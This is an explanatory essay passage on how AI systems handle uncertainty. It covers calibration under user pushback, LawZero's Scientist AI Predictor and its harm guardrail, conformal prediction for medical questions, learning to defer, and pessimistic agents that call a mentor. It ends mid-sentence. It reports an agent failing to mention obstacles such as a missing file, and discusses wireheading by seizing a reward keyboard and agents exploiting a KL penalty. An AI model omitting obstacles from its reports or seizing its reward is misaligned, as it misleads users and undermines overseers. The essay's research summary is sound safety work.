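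The same models overreacted to criticism. If a model is 80% sure and the adviser is right 70% of the time, agreement should raise its confidence to 90% and disagreement should lower it to 63%. The drop is larger in percentage points, but both kinds of advice change the odds by the same factor, 7/3, in opposite directions. Even measured by odds, the models gave disagreement more weight than agreement. A description based on these two biases was fitted to factual questions and also predicted the models' behaviour on reasoning questions. Both biases can occur in an ordinary chat, where the model's first answer stays visible while the user disputes it.

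Users often repeat an objection without adding anything new. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses scripted users who press a false answer by contradicting the model, saying they are certain, citing "a trusted reference" or insisting. If a model is 80% confident and the user is right 60% of the time, the first objection should lower the model's confidence to 73%. If the model treated each repetition as independent evidence, its confidence would fall to 54% after three objections and about 6% after ten. But the repetitions all come from one person's belief, so confidence should stay near 73%. A cited reference deserves more weight only if users who cite references usually report them correctly. The experiment also repeats the original question later, which can show whether the model gave way only briefly or its later answers changed too.

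### When the evidence is missing

If a model never receives a document, the document should not affect its confidence. The model may still be able to guess, but it should say that it is guessing. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that removed the images from questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In AbstentionBench, reasoning models also invented details that the researchers had deleted from a problem.

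Agents can fail by leaving out information. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A user who asked for a summary of that file will assume the agent read it and trust the summary accordingly. Even a summary that happens to be right gives the user a false idea of the evidence behind it.

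One remedy is to train on examples with the evidence removed. RLCR's training data, for instance, included some questions with their supporting paragraphs deleted. The training should also include examples where the evidence is present, or the model may simply learn to decline. Because calibration training often carries over poorly to unfamiliar tasks, the examples should cover the ways evidence goes missing in use, such as blank images, failed searches and files that will not open.

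Developers can also label each document with its source, date and track record. This supplies the $r$ that Bayes' rule needs, but the advice experiment shows that the model may not use a stated accuracy correctly. For missing files, ordinary software can record which files the agent opened and which searches failed, and show that record with the answer. This is more dependable than relying on the model to mention the problem, though the record does not show whether the agent understood the files it opened.

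### A predictor that learns who said what

A more ambitious design would build doubt about sources into the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind Scientist AI, a system planned by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit. Its scientific director is the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The system's central component, the Predictor, is a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" a probability of 0.05.

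Before training, a program would put every record into one of two forms. Proven theorems, direct measurements and the outputs of executed code would become factual statements. Nearly everything else would become a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. As Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI*, it is false that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. A false text can therefore enter the data as a true record of what somebody wrote.

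When the Predictor explains a record such as "A wrote X", it must include "X is true" among the possible explanations and estimate the probability that X is true. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bengio gave the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. A flat Earth would explain their statements, but so would a shared false belief, and only the second fits everything else we know about the planet. From another thousand posts by the same group, the Predictor would learn more about the group but hardly anything about the Earth. Because each record names its source, the Predictor could also learn which sources tend to be right.

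The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing all the data:

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context, $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is the prior, which gives more weight to explanations with short descriptions. The training loss is zero only when the Predictor's answers all equal $P_n$. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true, and the system averages over several sets of these statements.

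Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the data, the prior and its available hypotheses, and not on the consequences of giving them. An honest answer can still be wrong. They also define caution as avoiding unjustified certainty. With a tolerance of 10%, the Predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the ideal is below 90%, or below 5% when the ideal is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough computation. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the ideal ones for the questions users ask, and the result follows from that assumption in two lines.

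The design also requires a correct model of the world to be among the hypotheses. To make this plausible, Bengio and colleagues allow models written in ordinary language, mathematics or code, at any length. But the system may never have time to consider the correct model, as with Solomonoff's prior over every program.

### Forecasting without a stake in the outcome

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can have an incentive to make its own predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then makes sure of it. To avoid this, the Predictor's training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may reward or select a Predictor for what happens after its answers are released. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between versions of the network by how well their published forecasts turned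 out.

The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose publishing a probability $q$ of a bank run raises the actual probability to $0.1+0.5q$. A forecast of 10% would be wrong, because publishing it raises the probability to 15%. Only a forecast of 20% remains correct once published. If several forecasts would each remain correct, ordinary software outside the Predictor chooses between them by stated rules, such as taking the one with the lowest risk of harm.

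Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. The definition requires, roughly, that training treat Predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of futures that were equally probable beforehand. In their example, a Predictor's forecasts influence whether a number moves up or down, and the two directions are mirror images. An invariant Predictor cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. But it could steer towards 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the situation has. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

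A separate guardrail decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor for the probability of a harm $H$, which the designers have described in words, if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then withholds the answer if

$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\ge\alpha,$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate, $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\alpha$ is a limit set by the designers. LawZero imagines a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, but also expects a 30% chance of harm if it tells the user so. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7, which is an increase in the odds by a factor of more than 40. The system returns "noprediction". Unlike Bengio's earlier bound on worst-case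 harm, this rule uses the average over all hypotheses.

### What the safety argument assumes

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a Predictor that underestimated harm could get dangerous answers past it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set amount compared with never answering. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

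$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

To define $R$, they group randomly initialised networks by training loss and take the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof just averages over the groups, so everything depends on whether $R$ and $C$ are small. The argument for this, and for the safety of the whole system, has five premises:

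1. The harm requires many errors that fit together, so that no single mistake could cause it.
2. Few networks make such a combination of errors, even among those with the same training loss.
3. Training has no signal that favours these networks, and does not favour them much by accident.
4. Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the system towards harm.
5. The ideal Bayesian reasoner would itself be safe behind the guardrail.

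The second premise seems the most doubtful. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, only $10^{-20000}$ of networks would make all 10,000. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But errors in neural networks tend to cluster. If one misconception, for example about how slowly dependence on a chatbot develops, caused all 10,000 errors, 1% of networks would make them all. The argument is more convincing for harms that require many unrelated misjudgements than for harms that a single misconception could allow.

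The fifth premise does not rule out unknown unknowns. If the data contain too little evidence of a hazard, even a perfect Bayesian reasoner may consider it unlikely, and the guardrail will then let the answer through. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not establish whether the data are sufficient. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise limits its safety case to the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

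### Evidence and objections

So far the case for the Predictor is theoretical. The experiment on LawZero's research page tests a different question, whether existing language models can detect disturbances in their own internal activity. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that sorts the data must achieve but do not provide one. They suggest testing whether a Predictor answers consistently when a statement is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody said X". They also suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not prove it.

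Sorting the data into factual statements and communication acts may also be difficult. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, whereas the paper treats scientific theories that people have communicated as communication acts. Someone has to decide which findings count as established, and if they accept a false one, the Predictor would learn it as fact.

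A deeper objection is that the network might learn the wrong meaning of "X is true." In history or psychology, nearly all the data would be communication acts. If experts on a subject share a mistake, "X is true" and "experts would accept X" would explain their writings about equally well, so the Predictor might learn the second meaning. Bengio and colleagues reply that a real fact explains many kinds of evidence, including measurements, contradictions and translations, so the intended meaning should give the simplest explanation overall. They present this as an assumption to be tested. It seems reasonable where the evidence is varied, but weaker where nearly all of it comes from people who learned from one another.

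This is part of a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or how to get a system to report what it has learned. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the design offers enough for safety without fully solving the problem, because the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. He concedes that the network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

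Other critics doubt that a strong predictor would remain without goals. In response to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier paper on Scientist AI, a commenter on the online forum *LessWrong* argued that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself. Even without hidden aims, the commenter argued, it could then develop something equivalent to persistent goals wherever its model of the world differed from reality. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the related argument that the system would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Bengio and colleagues would answer that harmful steering requires coordinated errors, which are rare, and that training penalises them. That answer depends on the second and third premises.

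It would also be easy to turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he intends to build such an agent. He warned that an agent trained separately from the guardrail could learn to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. He proposes to train both as one network and to keep the agent from exploiting areas where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. This would help with errors in those areas, but it is less clear how it would help when the guardrail assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate.

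Some critics worry that the approach will come too late, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview he recorded with Bengio in April 2026. Bengio said LawZero planned to start with a "scrappy" version as a guardrail on other companies' agents. He added that the mathematics would probably not apply to that version because it would not meet all the conditions.

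## When should an uncertain system answer, abstain or hand over?

Suppose a hospital uses a program to answer routine medical questions. A wrong answer costs £100 on average, and passing a question to a doctor, who we assume for now is always right, costs £30. The program should answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 30%. C. K. Chow described the optimal rule of this kind in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The rule sets a confidence target, as a penalty for wrong answers does in a test, but here the target comes from the costs of the job.

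The table shows ten invented answers sorted by confidence. Coverage is the share of questions answered if the program stops at that row. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

| Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 95% | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 92% | no | 30% | 33% |
| 88% | yes | 40% | 25% |
| 81% | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 74% | yes | 60% | 17% |
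| 66% | no | 70% | 29% |
| 60% | yes | 80% | 25% |
| 52% | no | 90% | 33% |
| 45% | no | 100% | 40% |

With a target of 70%, the program answers six questions, one of them wrongly, and refers the other four. The mistake costs £100 and the referrals cost £120, for a total of £220. Answering everything would cost £400, and referring everything would cost £300.

Plotting the last two columns gives a risk-coverage curve. Risk generally rises with coverage, but here the confident error in the third row makes risk jump early, and it then falls as more correct answers are included.

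A hospital often can't express a missed cancer and an hour of a doctor's time in the same units. It can instead set a maximum selective risk and have the program answer as many questions as possible, or set a minimum coverage and have it make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same strategy as Chow's, which is to answer the questions with the lowest chance of error, but with a different cut-off. For a fixed coverage, the program's confidence only has to rank the questions correctly. Chow's rule also needs calibrated probabilities, because an overconfident program would answer too many questions.

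A limit on selective risk applies to the average across all the answers given, so a single answer can carry a higher risk. If at most 20% of answers may be wrong, the program can answer the sixth question even though its own confidence implies a 26% chance of error. The safer answers bring the average down but don't reduce the risk to the sixth patient.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a case: the program can't reliably pick the right answer, or the input is too unlike its training data. A confidence cut-off suits the first, while the second calls for a novelty detector, which can run before the program computes an answer.

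### Conformal prediction

Instead of choosing between one answer and none, a program can return a short list of answers. Conformal prediction makes such lists with a guarantee of how often they contain the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. For a program that diagnoses patients, with an error allowance of 10%, it works as follows:

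1. The developer collects 99 cases with known diagnoses that the program did not see in training.
2. Each case gets a score, which is one minus the probability that the program gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the program was badly wrong.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For $n$ cases and an error allowance $\alpha$, the rank is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
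4. For a new patient, the program works out the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were the true one, and keeps every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the program keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% gets one diagnosis, while a patient with 40%, 35% and 25% gets three.

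The list contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. Suppose we also score the new patient's true diagnosis, making 100 scores in total. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, nothing distinguishes the new score from the rest, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no higher than the cut-off exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% chance. Tied scores can only raise this chance.

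The argument holds however poor the program's probabilities are. If they were random numbers, the lists would still contain the truth at least 90% of the time, but they would be too long to be useful.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over patients. If a fifth of patients have rare conditions, and the lists contain the right condition for 70% of them and 95% of the others, the average is still 90%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that applied papers sometimes call the guarantee "personalized", although no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual case without further assumptions. A developer can set a separate cut-off for each group, but this takes more data.

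The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of 99 cases that the developer could have collected. For any one set, the long-run figure typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

The 90% guarantee applies to the lists as a whole, so it does not cover the natural policy of answering when a list has one entry and referring the patient otherwise. Suppose 50 of 100 patients get a single diagnosis, which is wrong for 10 of them, and the other 50 get longer lists that all contain the truth. The lists meet the 90% standard overall, but a hospital that acted on the single diagnoses would be wrong 20% of the time.

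The proof fails if new patients differ from the earlier ones, because the new score is then no longer equally likely to have every rank. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to correct for this by giving more weight to the held-out examples that resemble the new ones. If a fifth of the held-out cases are skin conditions but half of the new ones are, each held-out skin case should count 2.5 times. They convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, train a classifier to distinguish held-out prompts from new ones, and derive the weights from its output. On a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, coverage was more reliable than with the standard method. Weighting can't help when the right answers to the same questions have changed, for example after a new treatment guideline.

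### Certifying a medical question-answerer

In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies that apply conformal methods to language models. Contrary to their expectations, methods based on signals such as agreement between repeated answers tended to come closer to their target coverage and produce shorter lists of possible answers than methods based on token probabilities. Because free text has no fixed list of possible answers, some methods split a reply into separate claims and keep those that pass a calibrated cut-off, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

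Agreement among a model's answers does not reveal an error that the model repeats every time. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a system in which the small model Qwen3-8B answers each medical exam question eight times and looks up documents if the answers differ. On MedQA, a standard set of exam questions, all eight initial answers agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder, expert-level exam, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

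Wang and colleagues used two other signals to separate right from wrong unanimous answers. One was whether the eight written justifications supported each other. The other was whether the majority answer stayed the same after the system searched for evidence against it and answered eight more times with that evidence in view. Across three sets of questions, the majority changed for 14% to 27% of the wrong answers but only 3% to 6% of the right ones. The evidence itself caused most of these changes, since an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the MedQA answers when used alone. Still, most wrong answers did not change, and on MedQA the two signals together had an AUROC of only 0.685.

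Wang and colleagues then needed a cut-off that limits selective risk directly, which ordinary conformal prediction does not do. They used a related method called Learn-then-Test. It tries a range of cut-offs on questions with known answers and asks, for each one, how probable so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit:

$$p=P\bigl[\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le E\bigr]$$

$n$ is the number of answers that pass the cut-off, $E$ is how many of them are wrong, and Bin is the binomial distribution. If the limit on the error rate is 15%, 10 errors in 100 answers are weak evidence that the system meets it, because a system that is wrong 15% of the time would make 10 errors or fewer about 10% of the time. It would make 5 errors or fewer only about 0.16% of the time. The method picks the cut-off with the highest coverage among those that pass a strict test, which allows for the number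 of cut-offs tried.

With a limit of 15%, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The answered questions make up about 32% of all MedQA questions, and the other 68% would go to a clinician. With more held-out questions for setting the cut-off, the system could answer just over half of all questions at the same limit. But when the researchers pooled held-out questions from two different exams, no cut-off passed, because the error rates of the two sets differed too much.

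These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a limit of 15% is too loose for unsupervised medical advice. But the method can certify part of a mediocre system's output without assuming that its confidence is calibrated. A hospital would have to repeat the procedure with its own patients' questions, and again whenever those questions changed. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) also finds conformal prediction generally useful for identifying overconfident answers from medical models, though it calls for more study of some proprietary ones.

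### Who would do better on this case?

So far, the doctor has always been right. Real doctors make mistakes, and a program that considers only its own confidence may refer patients whom the doctor can't help either. In this invented example, the doctor has time for one of three patients:

| Patient | Program's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Change if the doctor decides |
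|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
| B | 70% | 95% | +25 points |
| C | 90% | 85% | −5 points |

The program is least certain about patient A, perhaps because the symptoms are ambiguous. But the doctor finds them ambiguous too, so referring A lowers the expected number of correct diagnoses from 2.15 to 2.10. Referring B raises it to 2.40.

Learning to defer means training a system to make this comparison. Besides its own chance of being right on case $x$, the system estimates the person's chance, and it hands over the case if

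$$P(\text{person right}\mid x)-P(\text{system right}\mid x)>c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the person's time, measured in units of the cost of an error. To learn the first probability, the developer needs past cases that record the person's decision as well as the truth. Perfect calibration of the program's confidence would not make up for missing records, because that confidence contains no information about what the doctor can see or knows.

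The records can also expose some confident errors. If the program is always wrong about one drug while doctors usually get it right, a model trained on both sets of decisions can learn to refer every question about that drug to a doctor. It can't learn this about a drug that never appears in the records. The estimates also go out of date when staff change, and a doctor who receives only difficult cases may tire and become less accurate than the records suggest. Some cautious agents hand decisions to a trusted mentor when a mistake might be irreversible, without estimating who would do better.

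### Does stated doubt help the person who receives it?

When a person makes the final decision, the system has to express its doubt in a way that improves that decision. Hullman and colleagues point out that a conformal list does not show how likely each entry is, so a doctor who receives "melanoma or psoriasis" needs another way to choose between them. Suppose missing a melanoma is 50 times as harmful as doing an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the chance of melanoma is above about 2%. A calibrated probability of 5% would tell the doctor to do the biopsy, but a list that included only conditions with a probability of at least 15% would leave melanoma out. A list can still remind a doctor of conditions she might have overlooked, and it suits people who want to guard against the worst case on it.

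Researchers have rarely tested whether uncertainty estimates help people make better decisions. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 methods for estimating language models' uncertainty, all intended to help users make decisions, and found few human studies. Of the 22 test sets used most often to evaluate the methods, 15 were multiple choice, and none involved decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. Nineteen of the methods learn from labelled data, and developers had discussed and tested performance on data unlike the training set for only 10 of them.

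Better calibration may not lead to better decisions. Devic and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. This could happen if people give advice too little weight, since exaggerated confidence would then compensate. But the same exaggeration would mislead anyone who took it at face value, so it seems a poor general policy. Devic and colleagues call for studies that compare people who receive advice with stated uncertainty, the same advice without it, or no advice.

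AI advice can also weaken people's own doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get advice from a language model, which the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong. In some groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" was free. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

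| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | no | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% |

People had to request the advice in the earlier experiments, while in experiment 4 it appeared automatically, with much the same effect. When no money was at stake, people with access to advice got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Those with access answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones. In experiment 2, where people rated their confidence from 0 to 100, average confidence was 29.6 without advice and 75.9 with it.

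Money made people request advice less often and follow it less, but it did not restore their caution. In experiment 3, people with advice and money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, that is an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions, while declining all six would have lost them nothing. People without advice lost about 3 cents.

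Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions so that following the advice would be a mistake, and people may be right to decline less often when advice is usually good. They also did not test an AI system that expresses doubt. In the earlier experiment on capital cities, people seldom relied on answers that opened with a hedge, so hedges might well restore some caution. But a confident error comes without a hedge, and these results suggest that people will often not doubt it on their own. Training people to use AI may not be enough to prevent this. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors who had such training were 14 percentage points less accurate in their diagnoses when a language model gave them wrong suggestions.

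### The cost of too many abstentions

Abstaining often does less harm than making a mistake. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering further medical tests and transferring a caller to a customer representative. But the extra work and any errors made after referral add up, and selective risk does not include them. If a service answered 32% of MedQA questions with a 9% error rate and referred the rest to clinicians who got 15% of them wrong, about 13% of all the answers would be wrong. Clinicians would also still have to answer about two-thirds of the questions.

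If 680 of every 1,000 questions go to clinicians who have time for 200, the other 480 have to wait, and some patients may be harmed by the delay. A hospital in this position has to set the cut-off partly by how many referrals its staff can handle. It may have to accept a higher error rate, hire more clinicians or stop using the program for some kinds of question.

Needless referrals can also reduce users' trust in a system. Devic and colleagues describe a commercial sepsis-detection tool that performed poorly in hospitals. Doctors and nurses came to trust it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions. That tool's problem was poor predictions rather than too many abstentions, but staff who keep receiving cases that a system could have handled may likewise start to ignore its uncertainty warnings.

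## How can an uncertain agent avoid mistakes that cannot be undone?

A hospital program that misjudges one patient can still do better on the next. But an agent that acts over a long period can change every situation it meets later, sometimes permanently. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

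Learning by trial and error relies on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. The agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that earned more reward. Theorists judge such an agent by its regret, which is the total reward of a good reference policy (a rule that picks an action in every situation) minus the agent's own total. If the agent can recover from an early mistake, the loss becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough life. It can't recover in what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one.

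Most earlier theorems avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that the agent periodically returns to its starting point, and others assume that it can always get from any state to any other. A third group compares the agent with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell, a state where all remaining actions are equally bad, performs perfectly. Exploring more thoroughly makes the problem worse. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

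When some mistakes cannot be undone, an agent needs a way to learn about them without making them. Most of the designs below rely on a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can act in the agent's place. The designs differ in how the agent decides when to be careful.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent with a list of world-models. Each world-model is a hypothesis that predicts what the agent will observe, and how much reward it will get, after any series of actions. The agent updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses what to do as follows:

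1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the likeliest ones until their total exceeds a share $\beta$ of its belief.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward in any of the models it kept.
3. It follows the policy for which this worst case is best.

In symbols, with $\mathcal M^\beta$ for the models it kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ for the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$,

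$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi.$$

Suppose a pessimistic agent has three world-models, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and rewards run from 0 to 1. A novel action gives a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, while a familiar action gives 0.7 in both. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the first model's probability is too low, so the agent keeps the first two models. The novel action's worst case is then 0, and the agent takes the familiar one. If $\beta$ is 0.85, the agent needs only the first model and takes the novel action. An agent that maximised its average reward over all three worlds would also take the novel action, which averages at least 0.90, while the familiar one averages at most 0.71. The third world affects the pessimistic agent's choice only if $\beta$ is at least 0.97, even if that world contains a disaster.

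An agent this cautious would rarely learn anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would collect in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also does so whenever every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

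They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it hands over to the mentor approaches zero. It can also do better. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

### Events without precedent

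According to the main safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause any given event in a very broad class unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it. The class contains every event that a program can recognise within limits on time and memory, which the designers set when they choose the world-models.

The proof uses one extra hypothesis for each event. Take the true world and make a copy that behaves identically until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Call this the doom model. As long as the event has not happened, the two models predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can make the doom model less likely relative to the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps the doom model on its list, and any policy that causes the event now has a worst case of zero.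 The agent therefore picks another policy or, if they all have a worst case of zero, calls the mentor. (For this to work, real rewards must always be above zero.)

Like a catch-all hypothesis, a doom model does not explain the danger. But it still makes definite predictions, because it copies the true model's predictions until the event happens.

The chance that the agent ever breaks precedent by causing the event is at most

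$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true world and $c$ is the doom model's prior as a fraction of $w$. If $w$ is 1% and $c$ is one in a thousand, keeping the chance below 1% takes a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which would raise $w$. But it would not raise $c$, and even with $w$ close to 1, $\beta$ would have to be 0.99999.

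Pessimism may also help with wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the reward on a keyboard. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward is whatever number someone types and the hypothesis that reward is the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses would expect little reward from this, because the takeover would make the operator unhappy and the second hypothesis would then predict a low reward. Cohen and Hutter call the argument informal and do not claim to have settled the matter.

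### Why copying people is not enough

A seemingly simpler approach is to train a model to imitate trustworthy people and then keep the agent close to that model. Developers of language models do something similar in reinforcement learning by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the agent's choices become less probable under the model it started from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail when that model is a good Bayesian imitator.

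A good imitator has to be uncertain about what the people it imitates would do in a situation with no precedent, so it gives some probability to many things they would never do. One of its hypotheses might be "after the first event of this kind, they act to maximise the reward at any cost". If the imitator gives this hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand, an agent can act on it for the rest of its life at a total penalty of about 10 bits ($\log_2 1000$). The limit on the penalty depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the event and the goal. More training data makes some simple events familiar, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

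The theorem is about ideal imitators, so they also trained Mixtral, an open language model, by reinforcement learning with this penalty. The original model still gave some probability to simple behaviour, and the trained model exploited that. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure. Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the person would do, which leaves the agent no such probability to exploit.

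### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect from an agent that simply maximises its average expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent avoids novel schemes because it has little to gain from them and a great deal to lose.

If a situation has a probability $p$ of leading at once to a reward of $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most

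$$(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)p.$$

With $L=1{,}000$, a 0.2% chance of permanent loss lowers the expected value to −1. At that point a mentor takes over from the agent's own policy until the expected value recovers. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

The agent's prior is Solomonoff's mixture of all programs, which makes new situations look dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen measure how new a moment is by the length of the shortest program that can read the agent's history and stop at that moment. A program that stops at the agent's first email to a head of state is short, while one that stops at its 48,213th routine email is longer because it has to contain that number. A doom model can include such a stopping program, and the prior gives the model more weight when that program is short.

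They prove two things about the agent:

- **Capability.** Among the first $T$ steps, the number at which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows hardly faster than $T^{2/3}$. Leaving constants aside, that is 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion.
- **Safety.** If $L$ is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes a given event before a mentor has caused it. The necessary $L$ doubles with every bit in the event's shortest description. With a still larger $L$, one precedent is not enough, and the event must have happened several times.

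The 2020 agent was guaranteed only to match a single mentor eventually, with no indication of how long that would take. The new one can learn from several mentors at a known rate, without having to search for the worst case among many world-models. Its safety condition also no longer depends on how probable the true world was at the start.

The price of safety could be very high, though. The expected number of steps at which low expected value forces a handover is at most

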